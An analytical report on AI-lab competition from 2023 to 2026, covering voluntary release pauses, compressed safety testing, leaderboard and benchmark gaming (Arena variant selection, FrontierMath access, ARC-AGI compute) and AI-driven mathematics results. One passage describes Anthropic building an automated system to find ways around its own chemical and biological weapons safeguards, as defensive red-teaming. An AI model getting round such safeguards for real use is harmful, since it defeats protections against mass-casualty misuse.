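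On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capability in Astra, an upcoming model. Its staff had reached this conclusion the night before. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines "Critical" as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or to plan and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal. OpenAI kept developing the model, but paused internal work with it that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring its reasoning and actions during training and testing. By mid-November the company had released a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, so any delay to that line of models lasted three months at most.

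Such announcements also benefit the company, because saying that a model may be too dangerous to release tells customers and investors how capable it is. This doesn't make the caution insincere, and OpenAI and Anthropic both took measures that required money and time. But it weakens the argument that restraint always puts a company at a competitive disadvantage, at least when the public knows what the company is withholding. When Anthropic kept Claude private in 2022, few people knew, and the company got little credit.

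On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced a broader pause at Anthropic. The company stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Anthropic had already planned a policy on the pace of development for January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) presents the company's voluntary steps alongside proposed legislation that would also bind its competitors.

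It is too early to measure what Anthropic lost by this pause. The pause came nine months after the company gave up its promise to pause, so it still chooses to hold models back at times, even though no rule requires it. Unlike this pause, the old pledge covered training as well as release. A company that continues training during a pause can keep much of its lead and release several improvements at once when the pause ends.

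### Competition or better tools

Shorter testing may have causes other than competition. OpenAI's explanation is that much of the work is now automated. It says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it can improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and has built automated tests to keep up. Every model the framework covers goes through these tests. Slower checks, such as expert attempts to misuse the model or laboratory studies in biology, follow only if the Safety Advisory Group asks for them.

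Smaller updates also need less testing. OpenAI does not ordinarily require extra safeguards for a model derived from one that was below the "High" threshold, unless it has reason to expect a significant jump in ability. This is sensible for a single update, since repeating months of tests on a nearly identical model would teach very little. But over a long series of updates, small changes could add up to a large one that no single review examined closely. A company that released a model every two months and tested each one for six months would also have three models in testing at any time.

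There is some evidence that automated tools can match large groups of people at finding weaknesses in safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a system that would find ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early, after comparing the system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, and the comparison covers one kind of safeguard. It provides little evidence about whether automated tests would notice an unfamiliar danger, such as the way GPT-4o behaved in long conversations.

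Better tools can't explain why GPT-4o's safety testing was short. The testers relied on human evaluators and a new protocol, so the first attempt should have taken longer than later ones. OpenAI's leaders had also set the release date before they knew the test results. If better tools had sped up the tests, staff would have had no reason to say the timing was squeezed or to promise more time in future.

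The evidence on o3 is less clear. It was a major new model, so a small update can't explain the short tests, and METR's complaint suggests that testers still needed time even with automation. But OpenAI had better automated tests by 2025 than it had for GPT-4, and these probably account for part of the reduction in testing time. Automation and the small size of the changes may be enough to explain short tests for routine updates since then.

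Competition also affects how much automation a laboratory needs. A company that released one model a year would have time for slow tests, but companies release models more often, in large part because of their rivals. Automated testing may therefore be a good response to a schedule that competition has set. To separate the effects of automation from those of competition, outsiders would need to know when testing of each model began and ended, which version the testers had, and whether anyone had already chosen the release date. OpenAI has committed to publishing the scope of its tests for major releases, but not the dates of those tests.

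## Benchmark scores and leaderboards as internal targets, 2023 to 2026

Before a release, laboratories also test how a model will rank against its competitors. A company can advertise a high rank on launch day, but a completed safety test attracts little attention. The best-known chatbot ranking started in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a University of California, Berkeley project, and is now called Arena. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that by April 2025, people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores.

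### From votes to a rating

Simply counting wins would be unfair, because some models face stronger opponents than others. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a strength, s, and assumes that

chance that A beats B = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a strength of 3 and B has a strength of 1, A should win 75% of their contests. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) traces this formula to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo. OpenAI used the same formula to score ChatGPT's replies during training, and the leaderboard applies it to whole models. The leaderboard shows the logarithm of each strength on a scale borrowed from chess, where a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 17-point lead only 52%.

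A computer adjusts all the ratings until the predicted chances of winning fit the recorded votes as closely as possible, as *VisionArena* (2024) explains for models that interpret images. Two models can be compared even if they were never matched against each other. If A is rated 100 points above B, and B 100 points above C, the formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time.

Differences between neighbouring ranks are often too small to mean much. On LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* of 29 December 2025, which ranked models by the websites they built, an Anthropic model led with 1512 points. The next three, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had 1480, 1479 and 1471, with error margins of 9 to 17 points, so any of them could have been the best of the three. Voters also reward style. *VisionArena* attributes the high rating of one open model largely to the way it wrote its answers.

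### Averaging several tests

A composite index combines many benchmarks into one number. The independent tester Artificial Analysis builds version 5.0.1 of its Intelligence Index from nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, coding, science and general. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, Mistral Large 4 scored 40.6, 18.9, 13.0 and 31.7 in the four categories, for an overall score of about 26.

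The choice of weights makes a large difference. Without the science category, the same model would score about 30. Tests also count unequally within a category. A test of long office projects, AA-Briefcase, makes up 15% of the whole index, while a test on professional documents makes up 5%. AA-Briefcase produces a rating similar to Arena's, which Artificial Analysis converts to a fraction with

(rating − 500) / 2000

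A model rated 1000 scores 0.25, which adds 3.75 points to its index total out of 100. Raising its rating by 100 would add another 0.75 points. Artificial Analysis publishes all these weights, so outsiders can check the index, but a laboratory can also calculate which improvements would raise its rank most.

### Llama 4's leaderboard entry

Meta released Llama 4, a family of open-weight models, in April 2025. One of them, Maverick, rose to second place on the Arena leaderboard, but users didn't find it that good. Meta had entered a version "optimized for conversationality" that was slightly different from the one it gave the public, according to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*.

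Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 unnamed models on Arena in March, just before the launch. It found another 16 on Arena's leaderboard for image questions. Google had the next most on the main leaderboard, with 10. Some of Meta's 27 were probably versions of other Llama 4 models, so they may not all have been candidates for the same place. But preparing so many takes staff time and compute, which suggests that Meta wanted a high rank and not just early feedback.

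Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later confirmed much of this as he left to start his own company. "Results were fudged a little bit," he told the Financial Times, adding that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (The Decoder). Because he was leaving, he had less reason to protect Meta and perhaps some reason to criticise it, but the Arena entry supports his account for at least one benchmark. He also said Mark Zuckerberg was furious, and Meta later reorganised its AI work.

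Other companies also treated Arena as a race. Google's Gemini took first place on 14 November 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and a newer version of Gemini regained the lead the next day. Singh and colleagues argue that a company could hardly top the leaderboard twice in a week unless it had been testing several versions at once. Their explanation is likely, though the dates don't show whether Google released the second version because of OpenAI. Elon Musk called a score of 1481 for xAI's Grok "not bad for now" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Says Grok's 1481 ELO 'Not Bad For Now'*). He also asked users to send him examples of Grok's mistakes alongside better answers from rivals.

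### Publishing the best of many variants

A company gains points through luck alone when it tests many variants in private and publishes only the best one. Suppose the variants are equally good, but chance differences in the votes give their scores a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, a single variant's score will be right, the highest of ten will be about 15 points (1.54 standard deviations) too high, and the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high.

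| Variants tested | Average gain if the standard deviation is 10 | Average gain if it is 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 |
| 10 | 15 | 8 |
| 27 | 20 | 10 |
| 50 | 22 | 11 |

Singh and colleagues tested this on Arena itself. They entered the same model twice under different names, and the two entries scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The rest of the study drew on 2 million votes covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Eight of the 13 authors worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

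Arena replied that the error margins of the two identical entries overlap, so the gap was ordinary noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that publishes only the higher score benefits from that noise.

Arena's objection to the size of the effect was stronger. The paper gives inconsistent figures from its simulation, reporting a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from testing 20 in another. In its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena objects that the result depends entirely on how much the simulated variants differ, which the researchers chose. Arena simulated identical variants and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes.

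That fits the table's last row if the standard deviation is 5. The margins in Cohere's experiment, roughly 20 points either way, imply a standard deviation of about 10. Halving the noise takes four times as many votes. A company that tests dozens of variants therefore probably gains 10 to 20 points from luck, depending on how many votes each variant gets. That was enough to move a model from fourth to second on the December 2025 website leaderboard, but much too little to make a weak model look like one of the best.

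Arena also argues that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. If a variant gains 15 points by luck in its first 2,000 votes, about half of that gain remains after 2,000 more, provided Arena pools all the votes. But companies and the press announce a rank at launch, when the bias is largest.

Real differences between variants raise another problem. Arena says a good benchmark should help a company find its best model. This is reasonable if the company releases that model and the voters' favourite is also better at other work. Singh and colleagues found reason to doubt the second condition. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. Arena replied that the gain is weak evidence about the live leaderboard because ArenaHard has only 500 fixed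 questions and an AI judge. That is a fair objection to the number, but it doesn't explain why the model improved so little on other tasks.

The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favoured large companies. Singh and colleagues found no private tests by academic laboratories and concluded that only some providers knew they could enter several variants. Arena answered that its rules had been public since March 2024, that anyone could enter as many variants as Arena had capacity for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine models. But it also promised to state explicitly that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the old rules were unclear. The acknowledgements in *Chatbot Arena* (2024) list Google and Microsoft among the project's supporters, though this isn't evidence that they received special treatment.

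Arena and the paper report similar shares of Arena's data going to open models, once open-weight models are included. Arena put the share at 40.9% and accused the paper of counting only 8.8%. The paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and lists another 29.7% separately for open-weight ones, for a total of 38.6%.

### FrontierMath and its owner

The main concern with a fixed set of questions is who has seen them. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. On 20 December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had scored just over 25% on it, while earlier models had scored less than 2%, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but its contract barred Epoch AI from disclosing this until the o3 announcement, and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know about the funding.

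Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. OpenAI could see the problems and solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch AI was still preparing as a separate test. Epoch AI could test any company's model but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems. OpenAI could therefore study a test that its competitors would face without the same access.

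In a comment on *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, wrote that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the FrontierMath problems. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported o3's score accurately, but said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on a separate set of problems (The Decoder).

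OpenAI has since commissioned harder problems for FrontierMath, but the benchmark no longer marks the limit of what AI can do in mathematics. By October 2026, OpenAI was testing a model on unsolved problems, for which no laboratory could own the answers in advance.

### ARC-AGI and the price of a score

On the same day, OpenAI announced another o3 result, this time on ARC-AGI, researcher François Chollet's benchmark of visual puzzles that people find easy. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, presented o3's scores alongside Altman at OpenAI's launch event.

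o3 scored 75.7% on 100 private puzzles, compared with 5% for GPT-4o, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). At current list prices, this cost about $26 per puzzle. With 172 times as much compute, it scored 87.5% and cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5. The larger run cost an extra $453,000 for about 12 more correct answers. OpenAI had little commercial reason to run a model this way, but the higher score made a better announcement.

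OpenAI had also trained this version of o3 on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. This makes the comparison with GPT-4o less fair, though it isn't cheating, because the private puzzles have different rules. ARC Prize could not tell how much the training had helped because it had no version of o3 without it to test.

OpenAI never released the version of o3 that set the record, so, as with Llama 4, the public score came from a model customers couldn't use. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that the o3 released in April 2025 scored 41% at its low setting and 53% at medium. OpenAI confirmed that this was a different model, which used less compute for each answer and wasn't directly trained on the puzzles. OpenAI had at least disclosed the record-setting model's training and compute when it announced the result.

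ARC Prize has made two harder versions since then, and the best models have now mastered both.

| Version | Early score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | GPT-4o: 5% | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | o3: below 3% | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7: below 1% | 100% with OpenAI's preferred setup; 70.3% with the standard one |

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in late March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* covers models' early failures on the benchmark. In July OpenAI objected to the official test setup. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning and condense long histories. It then solved all six levels of one game, although no leading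 model had got past the first level under the official setup.

By September ARC Prize was publishing scores for both kinds of setup. In the standard one, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the other, the company's own tools preserve the model's reasoning between moves. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in the other, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The whole test also cost less in the second setup, about $19,000 instead of $26,000.

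The choice of setup changes which model ranks first. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the standard ranking with 81.2%. On ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists each model's best score, GPT-6.2 Astra leads with 100%, against 97.72% for Fable 5.2. The standard setup is better for comparing models under equal conditions, while the best scores are more useful for estimating what a customer could get from them. Either company can call itself the leader, much as DeepMind and OpenAI each claimed a first in video games in 2019. ARC Prize plans a fourth version for early 2027.

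### Safeguards and their costs

Keeping the test questions secret is the best protection against memorised answers. It works most reliably when the model also runs offline, because testing a model on a company's servers means sending the company the questions. ARC Prize's annual contest requires offline entries and ranks the finalists on private puzzles. In 2025 the winning entry scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The 2026 winner reached 91.25%. The 8,466 teams made almost 12 entries each on average, so the best scores on the public leaderboard probably included some luck, which the private puzzles would have removed.

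The contest's rules also exclude the strongest closed models and make engineering more important. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. To run an open model on four modest GPUs, he had to remove parts of it and store much of the rest at three bits per value. He attributes the score to many such choices rather than one main idea, so the score reflects his skill at fitting a system to the contest as well as the model's ability.

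Secret tests are often small because good questions are expensive to write. On Epoch AI's separate set of 50 problems, a model with a true score of 25% could easily score anywhere from 13% to 37%. With all 300 problems, the range would be about 20% to 30%. The small set is large enough to detect a model that has memorised most of the answers, but too small to rank two similar models.

Independent runs stop a company from choosing which results to report. They also prevent a substitution like Llama 4's if the tester uses the model that customers get. But the tester has to pay for the runs or accept help from the companies it is judging. ARC Prize, for example, thanked OpenAI for credits that paid for extra testing of o3. The tester must also choose a setup, and the ARC-AGI-3 dispute shows how much that choice can matter.

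Singh and colleagues recommend that Arena limit each company to about three private variants at a time and publish every score. In the example above, a limit of three would cut the gain from luck from 20 points to 8. It would also give developers less feedback before a release, and having to publish poor scores might discourage them from testing early versions. Arena chose a milder rule, under which it will mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrive if the company has tested more than ten models in parallel. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label and still gets three-quarters of the gain from luck that it would get from testing 27.

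A better rule would be to discard the votes from before the release and rank the model only on new ones. This would remove any advantage from picking a variant that scored well by luck, however many variants the company had tried, and would delay the ranking only briefly. It would not stop a company from tuning its model to voters' tastes.

Laboratories can also keep some of their own tests away from the teams that train their models. This prevents those teams from tuning a model to the tests, but they also lose quick feedback on what to fix. Outsiders have no easy way to verify the separation. OpenAI employees had described FrontierMath as a "strongly held out" test, according to Besiroglu, but the agreement behind it was verbal and covered only training. Staff could still have compared ten versions of a model on the problems and kept the best. With 300 problems, this selection would add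 about 4 percentage points by luck, far too little to explain o3's rise from under 2% to 25%. Training on the problems could have explained the rise, and when OpenAI announced the score, outsiders had only its word that it had not done so.

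## Mathematics contests and open problems, 2024 to 2026

The questions at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) are new each July, so a laboratory can't train on them in advance, the way outsiders feared OpenAI might have with FrontierMath. School students from over 100 countries write full proofs for six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours each.

### From silver to gold

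In 2024 DeepMind used two systems built for mathematics to score 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a silver-medal result. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each used language models to score 35, exactly the gold threshold. Both solved the first five problems and failed the sixth, on which only six of the 630 students got full marks. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, considered Google DeepMind's result much more impressive than its 2024 one because a single model had worked within the students' time limit.

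| | DeepMind, 2024 | Google DeepMind, 2025 | OpenAI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | A version of Gemini Deep Think | An experimental language model |
| Questions | Translated by hand into formal language | Ordinary text | Ordinary text |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | The students' limit | The students' limit |
| Graders | Mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers | The IMO's own coordinators | Three former IMO medallists |

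Google trained its model further on proofs and gave it a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about the contest. OpenAI said its model had no training specific to the IMO. Its project was also small. Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math* introduces Alexander Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown as the three people behind it. According to Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025), OpenAI tried the olympiad problems after seeing how well the model did on related tasks, whereas with Dota 2 it had picked the target first and then built a system to reach it.

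Jackson (2025), in *OpenAI Model Wins Gold at International Mathematical Olympiad*, reports an objection from Thang Luong of Google DeepMind that OpenAI's graders had not used the official marking guidelines. Luong worked for a competitor, but his objection matters because losing one point on any of the five proofs would have meant silver. In OpenAI's favour, its graders had to agree unanimously, and it published the proofs for anyone to check.

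The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out that a team of students would do far better with several days per question, or if its leader could submit only the best of six attempts. He declined to comment on any AI result whose conditions the laboratory had not disclosed beforehand. The possibility of such differences makes it hard to say which of the two models was better, though it hardly affects the comparison with 2024, when no general language model was close to gold.

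### The 2025 announcement dispute

OpenAI announced its score two days before Google, and people soon accused it of taking attention from the students. The order of events was roughly this:

- About May 2025: the IMO emailed OpenAI about a version of the contest in Lean, the proof-checking language. OpenAI declined because it was working on proofs in ordinary language. (This is Brown's account.)
- 16 July: companies that were cooperating with the IMO met its representatives and agreed to announce nothing before 28 July, according to Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner.
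- Before the announcement: an IMO board member asked OpenAI to wait until after the award ceremony, according to Brown.
- Saturday 19 July, about 6 p.m. in eastern Australia, where the contest took place, and 1 a.m. in California: OpenAI posted its result. The ceremony had ended, but the closing party had not begun.
- Monday 21 July: Google announced its result, with the IMO's certification.

The time of OpenAI's post and the date of Google's are well documented, but what the organisers asked for is less certain. Demis Hassabis wrote that the IMO Board's "original request" was for all laboratories to wait until independent experts had verified the results and the students had received their acclaim. Brown replied to critics that nobody had asked OpenAI to wait beyond the ceremony. Both men may be right, because the organisers could easily have told Google, which had entered officially, something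 different from what they told OpenAI, which had not.

The 28 July date is second-hand. In another unconfirmed version, the IMO asked for a week's silence after the closing ceremony, and in a third, the participating companies agreed to wait only until Monday. If Samin was right, Google moved its announcement forward by a week. Hassabis's remark that "we've now been given permission" fits this. The organisers' obvious reason to relent was that OpenAI had already published, but neither Hassabis nor the IMO said so. A rumour that Google was merely waiting for its publicity department was wrong.

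There is no good evidence that OpenAI broke a promise. But it could have asked the organisers what they had agreed with the other laboratories, and it would have lost only the chance to be first by waiting two days.

### Old solutions announced as new

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, left more than a thousand problems, which a public website now tracks. In October 2025 some OpenAI researchers promoted claimed breakthroughs by GPT-5 on these problems, and Kevin Weil, then a vice president, wrote that the model had found solutions to ten unsolved ones. GPT-5 had found existing papers that solved them. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs the website, explained that "open" on the site meant only that he did not know of a solution. Weil deleted his post.

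Finding a forgotten proof is useful, and OpenAI could have announced that it had done so. Seven months later, when the post was gone, eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* cited the mistake as a reason for caution about OpenAI's next Erdős result. This time the result was new. An internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. By August, OpenAI could list five papers in which mathematicians had built on the result.

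### Who chose the problems

A laboratory can choose an open problem that suits its model, because no contest organiser sets the problem. First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems from outside experts, was an early attempt to prevent this. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes running an internal model on all ten that February.

Most of the later problems came from routine testing or a person's own interests. OpenAI found the unit-distance result while evaluating a new model on a collection of Erdős problems. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a function built from polynomials can be reversed. He thanked Akhil Mathew of the University of Chicago for suggesting it, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*. In August OpenAI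 released ten more results, again from tests of a model in development. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of the computing needed to find all ten solutions at roughly $2,000, which is low enough for a laboratory to try such problems without pressure from a rival.

OpenAI has said that rumours of a rival's success helped to prompt its Navier–Stokes effort of September 2026, which cost millions of dollars according to The Next Web. OpenAI's staff managed the search closely. According to the company's account, they gave separate groups of agents the four official versions of the problem. Two versions require a proof that fluid motion stays smooth, and two a proof that it can break down. About 100 agents first solved a related problem for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in roughly 50 hours. The staff then took agents off the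 other Millennium problems, gave them the Euler solution, and used Codex to pass useful ideas between groups.

Tristan Buckmaster became suspicious when he heard that OpenAI's proof used a smooth outside force on the fluid, because almost nobody except him and Alpöge was pursuing that approach. OpenAI's mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that the model had solved the Euler problem by a totally different method from theirs. Scientific American reported that the model's full Navier–Stokes proof did follow a method similar to theirs. But the official problem statement includes versions with an outside force, so the agents did not need a leak to try that approach.

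The rivalry made Buckmaster and Alpöge's papers less readable. They had checked their Euler proof in Lean on 22 August and wanted to spend weeks making it readable, but they published on 7 September after learning of OpenAI's result. Buckmaster apologised for the write-up, which he called "AI slop".

### The October release

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. OpenAI said it released them to share progress and help scientists, and did not mention any rival. Most results came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026).

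Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof. The full solutions amount to about 6% of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI had tried. Within four days it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which is normal for difficult mathematics. It published its prompts for only ten results, so outsiders usually could not see how it had posed a problem.

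Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that each result took $100 to $1,000 of computing. If failed attempts cost about the same, the whole batch of 4,000 cost between $400,000 and $4 million, possibly no more than the work on Navier–Stokes alone. The most important result, about the Riemann zeta function, probably cost much more than average, since OpenAI said it did not come from the standard procedure. The function's zeros (the inputs at which it equals zero) govern how the prime numbers are spaced.

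The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that all nontrivial zeros of the zeta function have real part 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes below x to roughly x^(7/8), while the full hypothesis would limit it to roughly x^(1/2). For x = 10^16, these limits are about 10^14 and 10^8, ignoring smaller factors.

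### Three results in two weeks

Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis on 20 November. Anthropic had already set Claude to work on the hypothesis that summer. According to Scientific American, Claude tried 650 ideas that failed, directed 60 other copies of itself, and received little from its human supervisors beyond encouragement such as "keep going". Claude did not prove the hypothesis, but it produced a new partial result, which Anthropic called an unintended byproduct of the request.

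Alpöge was more involved in the November proof. He started the search in an easier setting, then directed it towards another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. Claude made an important suggestion near the end, according to his account in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). The problem had interested him since he was a student, which explains the choice at least as well as competition with OpenAI does. He and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to Navier–Stokes the same day. That result looks more like an answer to OpenAI, though it also continued their earlier work.

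Hours later the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil announced that Alessandro Maria Masullo had a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Alpöge's news probably prompted the announcement, but it can't have prompted the work, because Masullo had shared it with other mathematicians months before, as Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

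The same caution applies to the next two results. On 2 December Google DeepMind proved a case of the 1984 Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers break into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. If √−5 is allowed, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). A number system's class group measures how badly the rule fails there. DeepMind proved that in the number systems built from square roots of negative numbers, the class group has on average exactly two elements that give the identity element when five copies are combined. Mathematicians had proved the corresponding case for three in 1971.

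Two systems of cooperating agents, Cogentic and Aletheia2, did the work with one human collaborator, Carlo Pagano of Concordia University, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026). Google did little to publicise this line of research. A week earlier it had posted six papers by Cogentic without a press release (杨, 2026, *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论*). If Google had wanted to upstage OpenAI or Anthropic, it would probably have publicised the work more.

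On 4 December OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Its internal model constructed a space that can be continuously deformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere, but never smoothly. OpenAI is the only author named on the six papers. 新智元's *王炸！OpenAI官宣攻克四维庞加莱猜想，难度比肩黎曼猜想* (2026) presents the result as following Claude's work on Riemann, but the reporter makes this comparison without a statement from OpenAI. The papers came two days after DeepMind's, which is weak evidence of when OpenAI started. Navier–Stokes is the only 2026 result for which a laboratory has said that a rival prompted the work.

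### What a computer-checked proof settles

Lean checks every step of a proof, which removes the usual risk of missing a mistake in a long argument. Alpöge's proof was 17 million lines long, too long to check by hand, but independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several checking programs.

People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they want to prove. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines "prime" as "odd". Lean would accept a short proof, because every even number above 2 is the sum of two odd numbers, but the famous problem would remain open. This risk is small when the statement is short and uses standard definitions. OpenAI's zeta result takes nine lines to state and uses the definition in Lean's shared library.

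A Lean proof also covers only what has been formalised. OpenAI gave two arguments against the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture and formalised one of them. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the checked theorem establishes one counterexample, while the papers claim infinitely many. The unformalised argument uses "lasagna modules", a tool that Kim Morrison had defined with two colleagues years before. Morrison (2026), in *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, was delighted by the result and invited readers to help formalise that argument too.

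Lean can't be used to settle who deserves credit for a proof, because it will accept one that depends on an idea from a paper the proof never mentions. Buckmaster credited his basic approach to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had developed it over several years before any AI was involved. OpenAI holds that claiming human authorship of a proof generated entirely by AI would be a misrepresentation. That is reasonable for the proof itself, but it leaves open how a company should credit the people whose ideas its model used.

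The larger gap is that mathematicians do not yet understand the proof. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a version for human readers, which passed 250,000 pages and which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Tao had said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a solution to require new mathematics or an unexpected connection. Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they will have to study the proof for months to find out whether it contains either.

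### Effects on mathematicians

An international group of mathematicians had listed many of these problems in June 2026, in the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* summarises its warnings, which include missing attribution, dependence on closed systems, and incentives to announce results in press releases and blog posts instead of reviewed journals. OpenAI has responded to some of these concerns by offering 100,000 scientists and mathematicians free access to its best ChatGPT models and promising to fund workshops on understanding AI-generated results. It had not released the model behind the October results, so mathematicians could study its proofs but not use it on their own problems.

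Quanta Magazine describes a customer-service worker named van Doorn, who had almost finished a master's degree in mathematics and took six months' leave in 2024 to work on the subject. He expected AI to overtake him, and he wanted to finish his projects while he was still better at mathematics than AI, so that the work would be his own.

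## Reorganising a laboratory that has fallen behind, 2025 to 2026

In August 2026, four months before Google DeepMind published its class-group result, Google changed the laboratory's leadership while its main language model was late and trailing competitors' models. Meta had rebuilt its AI division a year earlier, and OpenAI had declared a code red in December 2025. Meta mainly brought in new people, OpenAI postponed projects, and Google changed who had the final say.

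### Meta's new division

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that came close to OpenAI's best on several benchmarks and apparently cost much less to build. The Information reported that Meta, which had been the best-known maker of open-weight models, set up four "war rooms" of engineers to work out how DeepSeek had done it and what Meta could copy. Meta's Llama 4 disappointed users that April, and the company postponed the largest version, Behemoth.

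In June Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, which prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. Mark Zuckerberg put Meta's AI teams under Wang in a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and promised hundreds of billions of dollars for data centres. He also recruited researchers from competitors, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. An engineer quoted in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) said that Google raised pay for some of its staff during this period.

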